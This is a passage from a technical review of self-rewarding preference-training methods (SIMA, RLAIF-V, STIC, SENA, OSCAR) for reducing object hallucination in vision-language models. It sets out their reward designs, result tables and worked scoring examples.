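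Yet CHAIRs fell as the weight of the CLIP score rose, probably because CSR rarely has to compare answers as similar as the near-identical captions that make up OHD-Caps. Its search pushes the candidate groups apart, so the best and worst answers usually differ in many ways, and a coarse score can rank most pairs correctly. But as training removes the obvious errors, the remaining pairs become more alike, and CLIP's scores should become less useful. That may be one reason the gains shrink so quickly after the first round.

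Oh and Hwang also found a cheap improvement. Their F-CLIPScore takes the CLIP score of the sentence and of each of its $N$ nouns, and averages them:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

A score for a whole sentence uses a single vector, on which the word "bench" has only a small effect. This method scores "bench" separately, and a low score pulls the average down. Accuracy on the COCO images rose from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training, though CLIP models fine-tuned for the task did better, at 84%.

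The result is evidence about what causes hallucination. Jing and colleagues conclude from CLIP's mistakes that the vision encoder perceives wrongly. Oh and Hwang argue that the encoder captures enough information but the usual score fails to extract it. The comparison between CLIP and LLaVA on left and right supports Oh and Hwang, since both models used the same encoder and differed only in how they used its output. Oh and Hwang's second experiment is weaker support. They filtered LLaVA's training data with F-CLIPScore and reported a POPE accuracy of 55.5%, against 50.6% without filtering, but both are close to chance, and other filtering rates gave between 50.1% and 51.8%.

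### Finer verifiers

If the whole-sentence score is too coarse, the natural fix is to score smaller pieces, as F-CLIPScore does with nouns. *Fine-Grained Verifiers* (2024) argues more broadly that alignment methods for vision-language models often rely on coarse feedback and external datasets, which limits their scale and results. It proposes treating preference modeling as next-token prediction, the task a language model already performs.

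Another option is to replace CLIP with a scorer trained for the task. In *Scaling Inference Time Search with Vision Value Model* (2025), a trained value model guides the search for a caption. One baseline uses CLIP instead, much as CSR does when it selects sentences. Human raters and GPT both preferred the value model's captions. Training on those captions improved LLaVA-Next-7B by an average of 10.8% across nine benchmarks, and Qwen2-VL-7B by 7.3%.

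*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) also argues that coarse image-text scores miss small errors in objects, attributes, counts and relations. It trains a verifier by self-play, in a cycle that inserts an error into a description, checks the description, repairs it and checks it again. The errors must be hard to spot but gradable without a stronger outside judge. The verifier is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a full vision-language model that can answer questions about details instead of only comparing two vectors.

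## SIMA and RLAIF-V: the model as written critic and as checker of single claims

A vision-language model can judge an answer in words, so its judgment can reflect details that CLIP's single vector leaves out. Two methods from May 2024, SIMA and RLAIF-V, use a prompted model as the judge. SIMA prompts the model to pick the better of two whole answers, while RLAIF-V splits each answer into single claims and prompts the model to check them one at a time.

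### SIMA: two answers and a critic prompt

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMA (Self-Improvement Modality Alignment) in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*. Wang and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title in the Findings of NAACL, a computational-linguistics conference. SIMA has four steps.

1. SIMA draws 17,000 images and prompts from the model's own instruction data. For LLaVA-1.5, they come from the same detailed-description and complex-reasoning parts that CSR used.
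2. The model writes two answers to each prompt. For one, it always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding). For the other, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, at a temperature of 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat rarer.
3. The same model receives both answers in a critic prompt, writes a short comparison and names the better one.
4. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

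The critic prompt lists three criteria for an answer: it should not name absent objects or misdescribe present ones, and it should correctly describe the relations between objects and their attributes. The prompt also includes two worked examples of verdicts. Yuan and colleagues first trained their model on examples of judging, whereas SIMA uses only the prompt.

### An answer key in the prompt

The critic prompt also includes the dataset's own answer to the question, and this matters more than the criteria. All three criteria measure accuracy against this reference, and the model's task is to pick the answer that agrees with it better. A model could do that without using the image, by comparing the two candidate answers with the reference.

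The references come from LLaVA's instruction data, which the LLaVA team created with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues describe SIMA as free of external data and third-party models because LLaVA had already trained on these references. SIMA needs no new data, but a model cannot necessarily reproduce a text it has trained on, and if LLaVA could, it would have little need for SIMA. When the model judges its own answers against the references, it therefore uses information it could not have supplied itself, so SIMA is a weaker form of self-supervision than its name suggests.

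A reference answer that mentions a low wall but no bench might expose even an error that comes from the vision encoder. But the method only works on images that already have a good answer, and no reference lists everything. If the reference for the dog picture leaves out the car, an answer that correctly mentions the car looks worse than one that doesn't.

One of the worked examples in the prompt has a similar problem. The reference describes a horse in a field and mentions one potted plant. One answer mentions two plants and a book, and the other mentions neither. The example's verdict is that the second answer is better because it avoids the errors, with no penalty for omitting the plant. None of the three criteria covers omissions either, so the critic may favor answers that name fewer objects.

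### What SIMA's critic achieved

The team measured CHAIR on 5,000 COCO images, ten times as many as in the CSR experiments. They also trained a comparison model on pairs with the reference as the better answer and the model's own answer as the worse one. Each cell gives CHAIRs, then CHAIRi.

| Model | Before | Reference as better answer | SIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.8 / 11.7 | 47.3 / 11.2 | 40.9 / 10.4 |
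| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 / 10.8 | 47.2 / 10.8 | 45.8 / 10.6 |
| VILA-7B | 34.7 / 9.2 | 32.4 / 8.9 | 28.4 / 8.4 |

The gains are modest, and close to zero for the 13B model, whose CHAIRs was 45.4 after two more rounds with fresh prompts. SIMA did better than the method in the middle column, which had the same references, by using them to choose between the model's own answers. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that a model learns more from pairs it wrote itself.

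To test the critic, the team judged 500 pairs of answers by hand and compared their choices with the model's. LLaVA agreed with them on 89.8% of pairs, and on 78.2% when the prompt left out the three criteria. GPT-4V, with the full prompt, agreed on 95.6%. These figures overstate how well the models judge, because the human judges chose the second answer in 317 of the 500 pairs, so always choosing the second would have scored 63.4%. LLaVA also had the reference answer in its prompt. The ablations vary the criteria, the number of training passes and the sampling temperature, but they keep the reference, so they cannot show how well LLaVA judges without it.

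The criteria improved the critic much more than they improved the captions. Without the criteria, CHAIRs still fell from 50.8 to 41.5, which is 9.3 of the 9.9 points it fell with them. The critic gave the same verdict with both versions of the prompt on about 80% of pairs, so the training data was largely the same. The criteria helped more on Mementos, a benchmark of image sequences, where the F1 score for objects rose from 39.3% to 41.6% without them and to 46.1% with them.

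One published verdict shows the critic making errors when it compares answers with the reference. The picture is of a fruit market, and the reference mentions a man wearing a backpack. Both answers mention a backpack, and one adds a cell phone. With the full prompt, the critic reasonably rejects the answer with the phone. But one of its reasons is wrongly that the backpack isn't in the reference, and it overlooks the backpack in the answer it prefers. Without the criteria, it repeats this error and then prefers the answer it criticized. A long comparison of several texts is evidently hard for a 7B model, even when it is given the reference.

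### RLAIF-V: one claim at a time

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) makes judging easier by having the judge model check single claims instead of scoring a whole answer. The judge does this without a reference.

1. The model under training writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings and different random seeds. The answers then share a style and differ mainly in content.
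2. A text-only language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that can be true or false on their own. It leaves out opinions.
3. The same helper turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The judge, a vision-language model, receives the image and one question at a time. RLAIF-V records the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.
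5. A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes". The score of an answer is minus the number of rejected claims.
6. Two answers with different scores form a preference pair. RLAIF-V keeps at most two pairs per prompt.

For an answer $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

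Take the picture of the dog, the frisbee, the person and the car again, and this answer: "A dog jumps for a red frisbee beside a bench. A person watches. It looks like a fun afternoon." The last sentence is an opinion and drops out. With invented probabilities, the rest might go like this:

| Question | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog jumping for a frisbee? | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepted |
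| Is the frisbee red? | 0.88 | 0.10 | accepted |
| Is the dog beside a bench? | 0.31 | 0.66 | rejected |
| Is a person watching? | 0.90 | 0.08 | accepted |

The answer scores −1. A second answer, "A dog jumps for a frisbee while a person watches", has no rejected claims and scores 0, so it becomes the better answer of the pair.

Now suppose the judge mistakes the low wall for a bench and gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. Both answers score 0, so RLAIF-V forms no pair. The mistake does no direct damage, but training doesn't discourage the model from claiming there is a bench. The wrong answer would win only if the judge rejected a true claim in the other answer or missed more errors in one answer than in the other.

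The score ignores how many claims are correct. The answer "A dog" would also score 0, and it would beat a detailed description with a single error. Yu and colleagues tried scoring by the share of claims rejected instead, but this did worse than the plain count. People agreed with 83.3% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% for the count, and the trained model hallucinated in 27.1% of its image descriptions, compared with 13.3%. To limit the preference for short answers, the team dropped pairs with a very short better answer until the better and worse answers differed in length by less than one word on average. This controls the number of words but not the number of objects, and in later tests the trained 7B model named somewhat fewer of the objects present.

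Training runs for four rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new answers to 4,000 prompts, the answers are scored and paired, and the model is trained on the pairs with DPO. Fresh answers matter because a model that has stopped making an error learns little from old examples of it.

### The run with a larger judge and the run without one

RLAIF-V reports two training runs. In one, LLaVA-NeXT (34B) judges the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the other, OmniLMM (12B) judges its own answers. Xiong (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic*, lists RLAIF-V's claim splitting among self-rewarding methods, but only the 12B run is self-rewarding. The 7B run is ordinary training on a stronger model's labels, although that model is open.

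| Measure | 7B, judged by the 34B model | 12B, judged by itself | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object | 54.5 → 10.5 | 19.4 → 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Object mentions that are hallucinated | 27.8 → 5.2 | 10.9 → 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Answers with any hallucination, judged by people | 67.1 → 44.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 | 45.9 |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy | 73.5 → 76.8 | 86.5 → 88.0 | 83.4 |
| MMStar (general ability) | 33.3 → 35.4 | 39.7 → 40.9 | 50.4 |

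(All values are percentages. The two object measures come from Object HalBench, which works like CHAIR but uses eight different prompts for detailed descriptions.)

The 7B model ended up with fewer hallucinations than its judge, LLaVA-NeXT, which names an absent object in 12.6% of its descriptions. People found hallucinations in 53.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers. So a judge can write worse than the model it trains as long as it can recognize errors, and checking one claim seems easier than writing a whole description.

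The 12B run is the better evidence for self-rewarding. OmniLMM cut the share of its descriptions with a hallucinated object by about three quarters, without using a stronger vision-language model or a reference answer. In the human evaluation, which covers all kinds of errors, the number of answers with an error fell by about a third, from 77 to 52 of 146. That is a substantial improvement, but more than a third of the answers still contained an error. Object hallucination had become rare by then, so most of the remaining errors must have been of other kinds, or in answers to questions other than "describe this image".

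This setup is slightly less self-contained than the word "self" suggests, for two reasons. First, the helper that splits the answers is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which the team trained on examples from the 70B version, 2,000 for each of the helper's two tasks. It never receives the image, so it cannot correct how OmniLMM interprets it, but it takes over the language work that was so difficult for SIMA's critic. Second, the judge seems to remain the original OmniLMM in all four rounds while the writer changes, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' loop the judge changes with the writer.

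The comparison with GPT-4V also needs care. On a benchmark the team built, GPT-4 judged each model's answers against GPT-4V's. The trained 12B model won 58.1% of the comparisons on trustworthiness but only 28.3% on overall quality.

### How much the splitting matters

The team tested the splitting by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on labels from four sources. Before training, 54.5% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object.

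| Source of the labels | Agreement with people | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| 34B judge, single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 34B judge, one score for the whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 12B judge, single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V (the VLFeedback dataset) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on one score per answer brought almost no improvement. The 12B judge that checked single claims did far better than the 34B judge that scored whole answers, so the form of the question mattered more than the size of the judge. The whole-answer scores came from a long prompt with several criteria and no reference answer, so they also give some idea of how well SIMA's critic might work without its reference answers.

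The agreement figures deserve less weight than the training results. Yu and colleagues counted a pair as agreed if people found the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so ties count in the judge's favor. This makes the figures not comparable to SIMA's 89.8%, for which people had to choose one answer. The figures for RLAIF-V's own judges are also multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a small sample.

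A whole-answer judge did much better in Zhou and colleagues' loop without CLIP, where LLaVA-1.5-7B chose between two complete answers. The method halved hallucination there but had no effect in another paper, and the reason is not well understood. Choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring each one, and the experiments also used different prompts and training data.

Others have tried to improve the models that judge whole answers. LLaVA-Critic is a model trained specifically to evaluate answers. In *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) try to remove bias from a model's judgment of its own output.

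A separate experiment supports the sampling step. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from RLHF-V's hand-corrected dataset and built new pairs from LLaVA's own answers, using the 34B model as the judge. After training on these pairs, the model hallucinated objects in 10.1% of its descriptions, compared with 28.5% after training on the original human data. When they used the human corrections as the better answers in the new pairs, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though the corrections were more accurate than any of LLaVA's answers. They suspect that the model learns superficial differences in style when the two answers come from different writers.

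The splitting is slow. On eight GPUs, scoring the answers took about 50 hours for each run, while the DPO training took 6 hours for the 7B model and 8 for the 12B model. The labels are reusable, though. Pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in four other models, and *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) used about 83,000 of RLAIF-V's released pairs to train a reward model.

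The trained model can also rank several sampled answers without claim checking, using the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. This score favors short answers, so the team divides it by the number of tokens. In a test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the selected answers were 7.7 words shorter than average before this correction and 3.9 words longer after it. With 16 samples per question, the 12B model's human-judged hallucination rate fell further, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

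### Worse answers made on purpose

Deliberately making one answer in each pair bad removes the need to judge the answers. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this with STIC, a method presented in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*. STIC needs only images, and the team used 6,000 from COCO without their labels.

For the better answer, the model follows a long prompt that asks it to describe the main subjects, the setting, the mood and the colors. For the worse answer, STIC chooses at random, with equal odds, between a misleading prompt, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene," and an ordinary prompt with a damaged image, which has shifted colors or low resolution. DPO then treats both texts as answers to the same neutral prompt about the original image. Nobody checks whether the better answer is actually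 better. A second stage trains the model on 5,000 of its old instruction examples, with its own image descriptions added to the questions.

STIC raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 45.3 to 47.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 54.7 to 58.7 for the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B. The worse answers contributed to this gain. Training on the better answers alone raised the score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 68.9 to 71.8, while the full method raised it to 75.3. But these benchmarks test question answering and general ability, and none of them measures object hallucination in descriptions.

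*Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2025) also has the model write the questions. Its method, SENA, adds heavy noise to an image and uses the model's answer to the noisy version as the worse answer. To produce the better answer, the model answers from the clean image, describes the image, and then revises its answer using the description. An extra loss term makes the descriptions more likely.

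In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, one round of training with noise pairs alone lowered AMBER's CHAIR from 7.6 to 7.4, while accuracy on its yes/no questions fell from 71.7% to 70.4%. Adding either a check that each question is answerable or the revision step brought CHAIR to 6.3, and adding the extra loss term brought it to 6.5. All three together gave 5.6 after one round and 4.9 after three. The damaged images alone therefore did very little to reduce hallucination. Two of the three additions require the model to re-examine its own text with the image present, which brings back some of the judging that the noise was supposed to replace.

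Tan and colleagues also tested the other systems on AMBER, all with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the starting point.

| Model | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 35.1 | 51.8 |
| + STIC | 7.6 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| + SIMA | 6.4 | 26.1 | 47.4 |
| + SENA | 4.9 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| + CSR | 3.8 | 16.9 | 45.0 |
| + RLAIF-V (34B judge) | 2.9 | 16.0 | 50.2 |

STIC changed almost nothing in this test. RLAIF-V had the lowest hallucination rates, but it was also the only system in the table that used a much larger vision-language model as its judge. The test does not include the OmniLMM run, which would be a fairer comparison with the others. Tan and colleagues measured RLAIF-V's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions at 54.2%, while RLAIF-V's developers reported 76.8%, so the two teams probably asked or scored the questions differently.

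STIC's weak result on hallucination makes sense given how it builds its pairs. When a prompt asks for imaginary objects, the model invents them because it was told to. DPO can teach it not to do this under a neutral prompt, but it rarely did so anyway. Some of the invented text is also recognizable by its wording. In one example, the worse answer describes things that "you might imagine" just outside the frame, and a model could learn to avoid that phrase without becoming any more accurate. An answer to a color-shifted image may accurately describe the image the model received. Rejecting "a purple jacket" when the original jacket is blue may help with colors, but it has little to do with inventing objects such as benches.

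The most important errors are those the model makes with a clean image and an ordinary prompt, and both designs put these in the better answer. If the worse answer contains the same error, the pair provides no signal against it. Noise can even reinforce the error. Suppose the model mistakes a low wall for a bench in the clean image, and the noise hides the wall completely. Then only the better answer mentions a bench, and DPO makes the model more likely to mention one.

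## OSCAR: asking the model whether each sentence is true of the image

OSCAR (Online Self-CAlibRation) goes back to judging the answers a model writes under normal conditions, but one sentence at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues presented it at the AI conference IJCAI in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model checks each of its own sentences for objects that aren't in the image, and a tree search looks for sentences that lead to accurate captions. They argue that the alternative, training on captions from a stronger model, can make a weaker model hallucinate more.

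### Captions from a stronger teacher

Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B write detailed descriptions of random images from LLaVA's instruction data. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B to reproduce 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 of these captions, without any preference pairs. Qwen3-VL is clearly better at recognizing objects, with a POPE score (F1) of 88.91 against LLaVA's 85.87. Yet every fine-tuned version of LLaVA scored below 85.87, and the scores fell further as the training data grew. Hallucination on AMBER also got worse. A second experiment compared 10,000 captions from different sources:

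| Captions used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER CHAIR | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Written by Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2 | 62.7 | 6.1 |
| Written by LLaVA | 7.5 | 30.6 | 3.4 |
| Written by LLaVA and selected by OSCAR | 4.5 | 15.4 | 1.4 |

The proposed cause is a mismatch between what the captions describe and what the student, LLaVA, can see. In one example, the teacher's caption mentions a mouse near a laptop and a floor lamp in the background. If LLaVA's visual tokens hold no usable evidence of the lamp, the model can only fit the caption by predicting a lamp from what such rooms usually contain, so training strengthens its language prior. After fine-tuning, the student did not name the mouse or the lamp in this picture, but it invented a mirror, a poster and a blue wall.

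The idea predates OSCAR. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argued in *Less is More* that overly detailed captions teach a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can perceive. Wherever a training caption continues, the usual loss lowers the probability of stopping. They removed this penalty and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B again on its original instruction data. CHAIRs fell from 50.0 to 36.8, while caption length fell from 101 to 76 words and object recall from 77.1 to 74.3.

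Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the mismatch more directly. They turned detailed captions into questions, had the model answer each question several times, and used Google's Gemini to edit out the details that the model often got wrong. Human raters found 33.4% of LLaVA-7B's statements wrong after fine-tuning on the original captions, and 17.1% after fine-tuning on the edited ones. Errors in the training text are an unlikely explanation for the higher rate, because people wrote the original captions. Simply cutting sentences from the captions gave a worse balance of accuracy and detail. But training on the edited captions also halved the length of the model's own captions and reduced the share of reference facts they covered from 48.1% to 31.8%.

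The Qwen3-VL experiment is harder to interpret because the teacher's captions are long and contain errors. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) measured both models on AMBER. Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions were three times as long as LLaVA's (296 tokens against 97) and covered more of the annotated objects (74.5% against 51.7%), but 60.1% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object. A student that matched the teacher exactly would therefore have a Hal of about 60, and LLaVA's was 62.7 after fine-tuning. Much of the increase may come from longer captions, which offer more chances for error. The rise in CHAIR is better evidence of a mismatch, since Qwen3-VL's own CHAIR was 7.6, the same as LLaVA's before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't list Cover or caption length for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much correct detail they gained.

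Stronger teachers are not always harmful, either. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V correct LLaVA's answers with as few changes as possible. Their method, OPA-DPO, fine-tunes the model on these corrections and on reference answers, then applies an extended form of DPO. With 4,800 examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal fell from 34.7 to 23.2 after the fine-tuning and to 11.6 after DPO. A teacher that only corrects the student's text adds few details that the student would not have mentioned. This suggests that the harm comes from captions that the teacher writes from scratch at its own level of detail.

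### Asking about one object

Chen and colleagues instead take their supervision from the model's own answers to simple questions. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall where there was none, but correctly answered no when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" A model is more accurate when it checks for an object than when it describes the image, which they call the generative-discriminative gap.

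To measure the gap, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images, then asked it whether each hallucinated object in its captions was in the image. Deleting the objects it said were absent cut CHAIRs from 49.0 to 36.0 and CHAIRi from 14.3 to 9.3.

However, the test's questions cover only objects already known from COCO's annotations to be hallucinated, so the test can't measure how many real objects the same check would delete. A model that answered no to every question would bring both rates to zero.

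Wang and Lai found that, across four models and two datasets, the models wrongly denied 1% to 9% of the real objects they had named. Even a low rate matters because captions contain far more real objects than hallucinated ones. On another 500 COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 1,232 real objects and 431 hallucinated ones. One experiment used the model's yes/no probabilities to block objects as it wrote, with a threshold set to refuse about a fifth of them. This left 210 hallucinated objects and removed 76 of the real ones. The gap is therefore real and useful, although the models still approved 38% to 56% of their hallucinated objects when asked.

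A model can deny something it has just written when asked about it separately. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the momentum of the preceding text, which a separate question interrupts. Wang and Lai tested this explanation by putting the caption written so far before the question. Only 14% to 24% of the correct denials changed to yes, so the preceding text explains only part of the gap between what the model writes and what it answers.

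The form of the decision may explain some of the rest. When writing a caption, the model has to produce some next word, and it can choose "clock" at a probability of 0.3 if every other word is less likely. When asked whether there is a clock, it chooses only between yes and no.

### Searching for a good caption

An accurate sentence can still lead to errors later in the caption. If a caption opens by saying that a dog is surrounded by various objects, the next sentence will probably have to name some. OSCAR therefore evaluates a sentence partly by what the model writes after it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had already combined this search with DPO for text-only reasoning problems, and OSCAR uses nearly the same formulas.

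Each branch of the tree is a possible next sentence. The search repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting from an empty caption, it follows the most promising sentences until it reaches the end of a branch.
2. Expansion: the model samples several possible next sentences, and OSCAR drops any that are too similar to one another.
3. Evaluation: each new sentence receives a value.
4. Backup: the new values update the scores of all the sentences that led there.

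For a caption so far $s$, the selection step picks the next sentence $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the current estimate of how good the captions are after this choice, and $N$ counts how often the search has visited a caption or tried a sentence. The second term is a bonus for sentences the search has rarely tried, and $c$, set to 1 in the experiments, scales it. The factor $p$ is the model's probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length to the power 1.25.

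With the formula as printed, the bonus is tiny. A ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.7 per token has a $p$ of about 0.0016. Unless the code rescales the bonus, the search will follow $Q$ almost entirely.

The value of a new sentence is the sum of two rewards:

$$\text{value} = r_{\text{proc}} + r_{\text{out}}$$

OSCAR computes the sentence reward $r_{\text{proc}}$ by asking the model whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image. The reward is the probability that the model answers "No". Unlike the clock question, which names a single object, this question requires the model to find the objects in the sentence and check all of them in one answer.

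For the caption reward $r_{\text{out}}$, the model first finishes the caption, always choosing the most probable next token. A script then checks the caption's objects against COCO's annotations for that image, much as CHAIR does. If any object is not in the annotations, the reward is zero. Otherwise, OSCAR prompts for a score from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, fluency and lack of repetition, and divides it by 10.

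The backup step works with changes in value:

$$Q(s_t,a) = \text{value}(s_{t+1}) - \text{value}(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the caption after adding sentence $a$, $V$ is the average $Q$ of the sentences that follow it, weighted by visits, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

### A small tree in numbers

This example uses the picture of the dog, the frisbee, the person and the car again, with invented rewards. The search has tried two opening sentences and two continuations of each. Every caption ends after two sentences, and there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$). The empty caption has a value of 0, and each continuation has one visit.

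| Sentence | $r_{\text{proc}}$ | $r_{\text{out}}$ | Value | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A dog leaps for a frisbee." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.125 |
| A1: "A person watches nearby." | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.65 | −0.05 |
| A2: "A car is parked by a bench." | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.10 |
| B: "A dog plays among various objects." | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| B1: "There is a bench behind it." | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.47 |
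| B2: "A bench and a backpack are nearby." | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.57 |

Sentence B has a slightly better sentence reward than A because it names no absent object. But the model's most probable continuation of B is B1, which mentions the bench, so B gets no caption reward. The backup then averages over both continuations of each sentence. For A, the average $Q$ of the next sentences is (−0.05 − 1.10)/2 = −0.575, so A's $Q$ is 1.70 − 0.575 = 1.125. The same calculation for B gives 0.40. With no discount, the intermediate values cancel out, and the $Q$ of an opening sentence is the average value of the finished captions that begin with it.

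OSCAR takes preference pairs from the tree in two ways. One is to compare whole captions by adding up $Q$ along each path. A followed by A1 has the highest total, 1.075, and B followed by B2 has the lowest, −0.17, so these two captions form a pair.

OSCAR also compares siblings, which are alternative sentences at the same point in a caption. At each step along the best path, it pairs the chosen sentence with its worst alternative if their $Q$ values differ by at least 0.05. Here, this adds two pairs, with A preferred to B and A plus A1 preferred to A plus A2.

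The last pair gives DPO a more precise signal than two unrelated captions would. Both texts begin with sentence A, which cancels out in the loss, so training changes only the preference between A1 and A2. The true mention of the car still loses probability along with the false mention of the bench, but the rest of the caption is unaffected. The pair A over B discourages an opening that is accurate but tends to lead to invented objects.

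### COCO's annotations in the reward

The gate compares captions with the objects that people annotated in COCO, so OSCAR relies on labels. It needs no new annotations for these images, but it could not run unchanged on unlabelled photographs. Similarly, the text-only method of Xie and colleagues takes part of its reward from the model's evaluation of its own steps and the rest from the known correct answer.

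The gate works much like CHAIR, so a lower CHAIR score partly shows that the model has learned to pass the check it trained on. AMBER is a better test because it uses different images and a longer list of objects.

The reward does not favor complete captions. A caption that names no COCO object passes the gate, and the quality score does not measure how much of the image the caption covers. Objects outside COCO's 80 categories, such as a lamp, also pass the gate unchecked, although the sentence reward may still penalize any that are not in the image. In a published example, the trained model's caption ends by mentioning "everyday objects and personal items", a phrase so vague that it can't fail the gate.

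### Results over three rounds

Chen and colleagues trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 for three rounds of 120,000 preference pairs each. The images and prompts came from LLaVA's instruction data. As in CSR, the updated model writes the captions for the next round and serves as the new DPO reference.

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | AMBER CHAIR | Hal | Cover | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 31.2 | 49.6 | 85.87 |
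| Round 1 | 32.0 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 22.1 | 46.0 | 86.04 |
| Round 2 | 28.6 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 19.4 | 45.4 | 86.07 |
| Round 3 | 27.6 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 17.2 | 45.7 | 86.22 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 30.3 | 50.9 | 86.67 |
| Round 1 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 45.8 | 86.89 |
| Round 2 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 48.7 | 87.20 |
| Round 3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 47.6 | 87.26 |

The 7B model improved almost as much on AMBER as on COCO. Its CHAIRi on COCO fell by 43% and its CHAIR on AMBER by 41%, so the gains do not come only from learning COCO's categories. The 13B model improved more on both tests, but its CHAIRi fell by 78% and its AMBER CHAIR by 59%. Some of its large improvement on COCO probably comes from the match between the gate and the measure.

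Both models name fewer of the objects that are present, with Cover falling by 3.9 points for the 7B model and 3.3 for the 13B model. Object recall likewise fell in all four preference-trained LLaVA models that Lee tested. Most of the loss in Cover came in the first round. Hallucination continued to fall afterwards while Cover held steady or recovered slightly, so the later reductions in hallucination can't come simply from naming fewer objects.

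The effect on general ability is mixed. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images, the 7B model's score rose from 32.5 to 34.6, while the 13B model's fell from 37.6 to 36.5. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions improved from 72.2% to 75.8% for the 7B model and from 67.9% to 72.4% for the 13B model. POPE scores hardly changed, as with CSR.

Chen and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, but their comparison, which includes STIC and SIMA, leaves out several stronger methods. The AMBER scores below are all for models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Tan and colleagues measured the CSR scores, and Yang and colleagues measured those for RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO.

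| Method | Outside help | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR, round 3 | COCO annotations | 4.5 | 17.2 | 45.7 |
| CSR | CLIP | 3.8 | 16.9 | 45.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 34B judge | 3.0 | 16.2 | 50.4 |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrections | 2.2 | 11.6 | 47.9 |

The teams' measurements of the untrained model differ by up to 4 points on Hal, so small gaps in this table mean little. Even so, OSCAR does no better than CSR, which used no object annotations. Models trained with RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO hallucinate less and cover more of the image, though both methods depend on a stronger vision-language model.

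### The contribution of the model's own verdicts

One experiment adds OSCAR's components separately, with a single round of training on the 7B model.

| Sentence reward | Gated caption reward | Tree search | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| yes | – | – | 46.7 | 13.8 |
| yes | – | yes | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| – | yes | yes | 44.0 | 12.6 |
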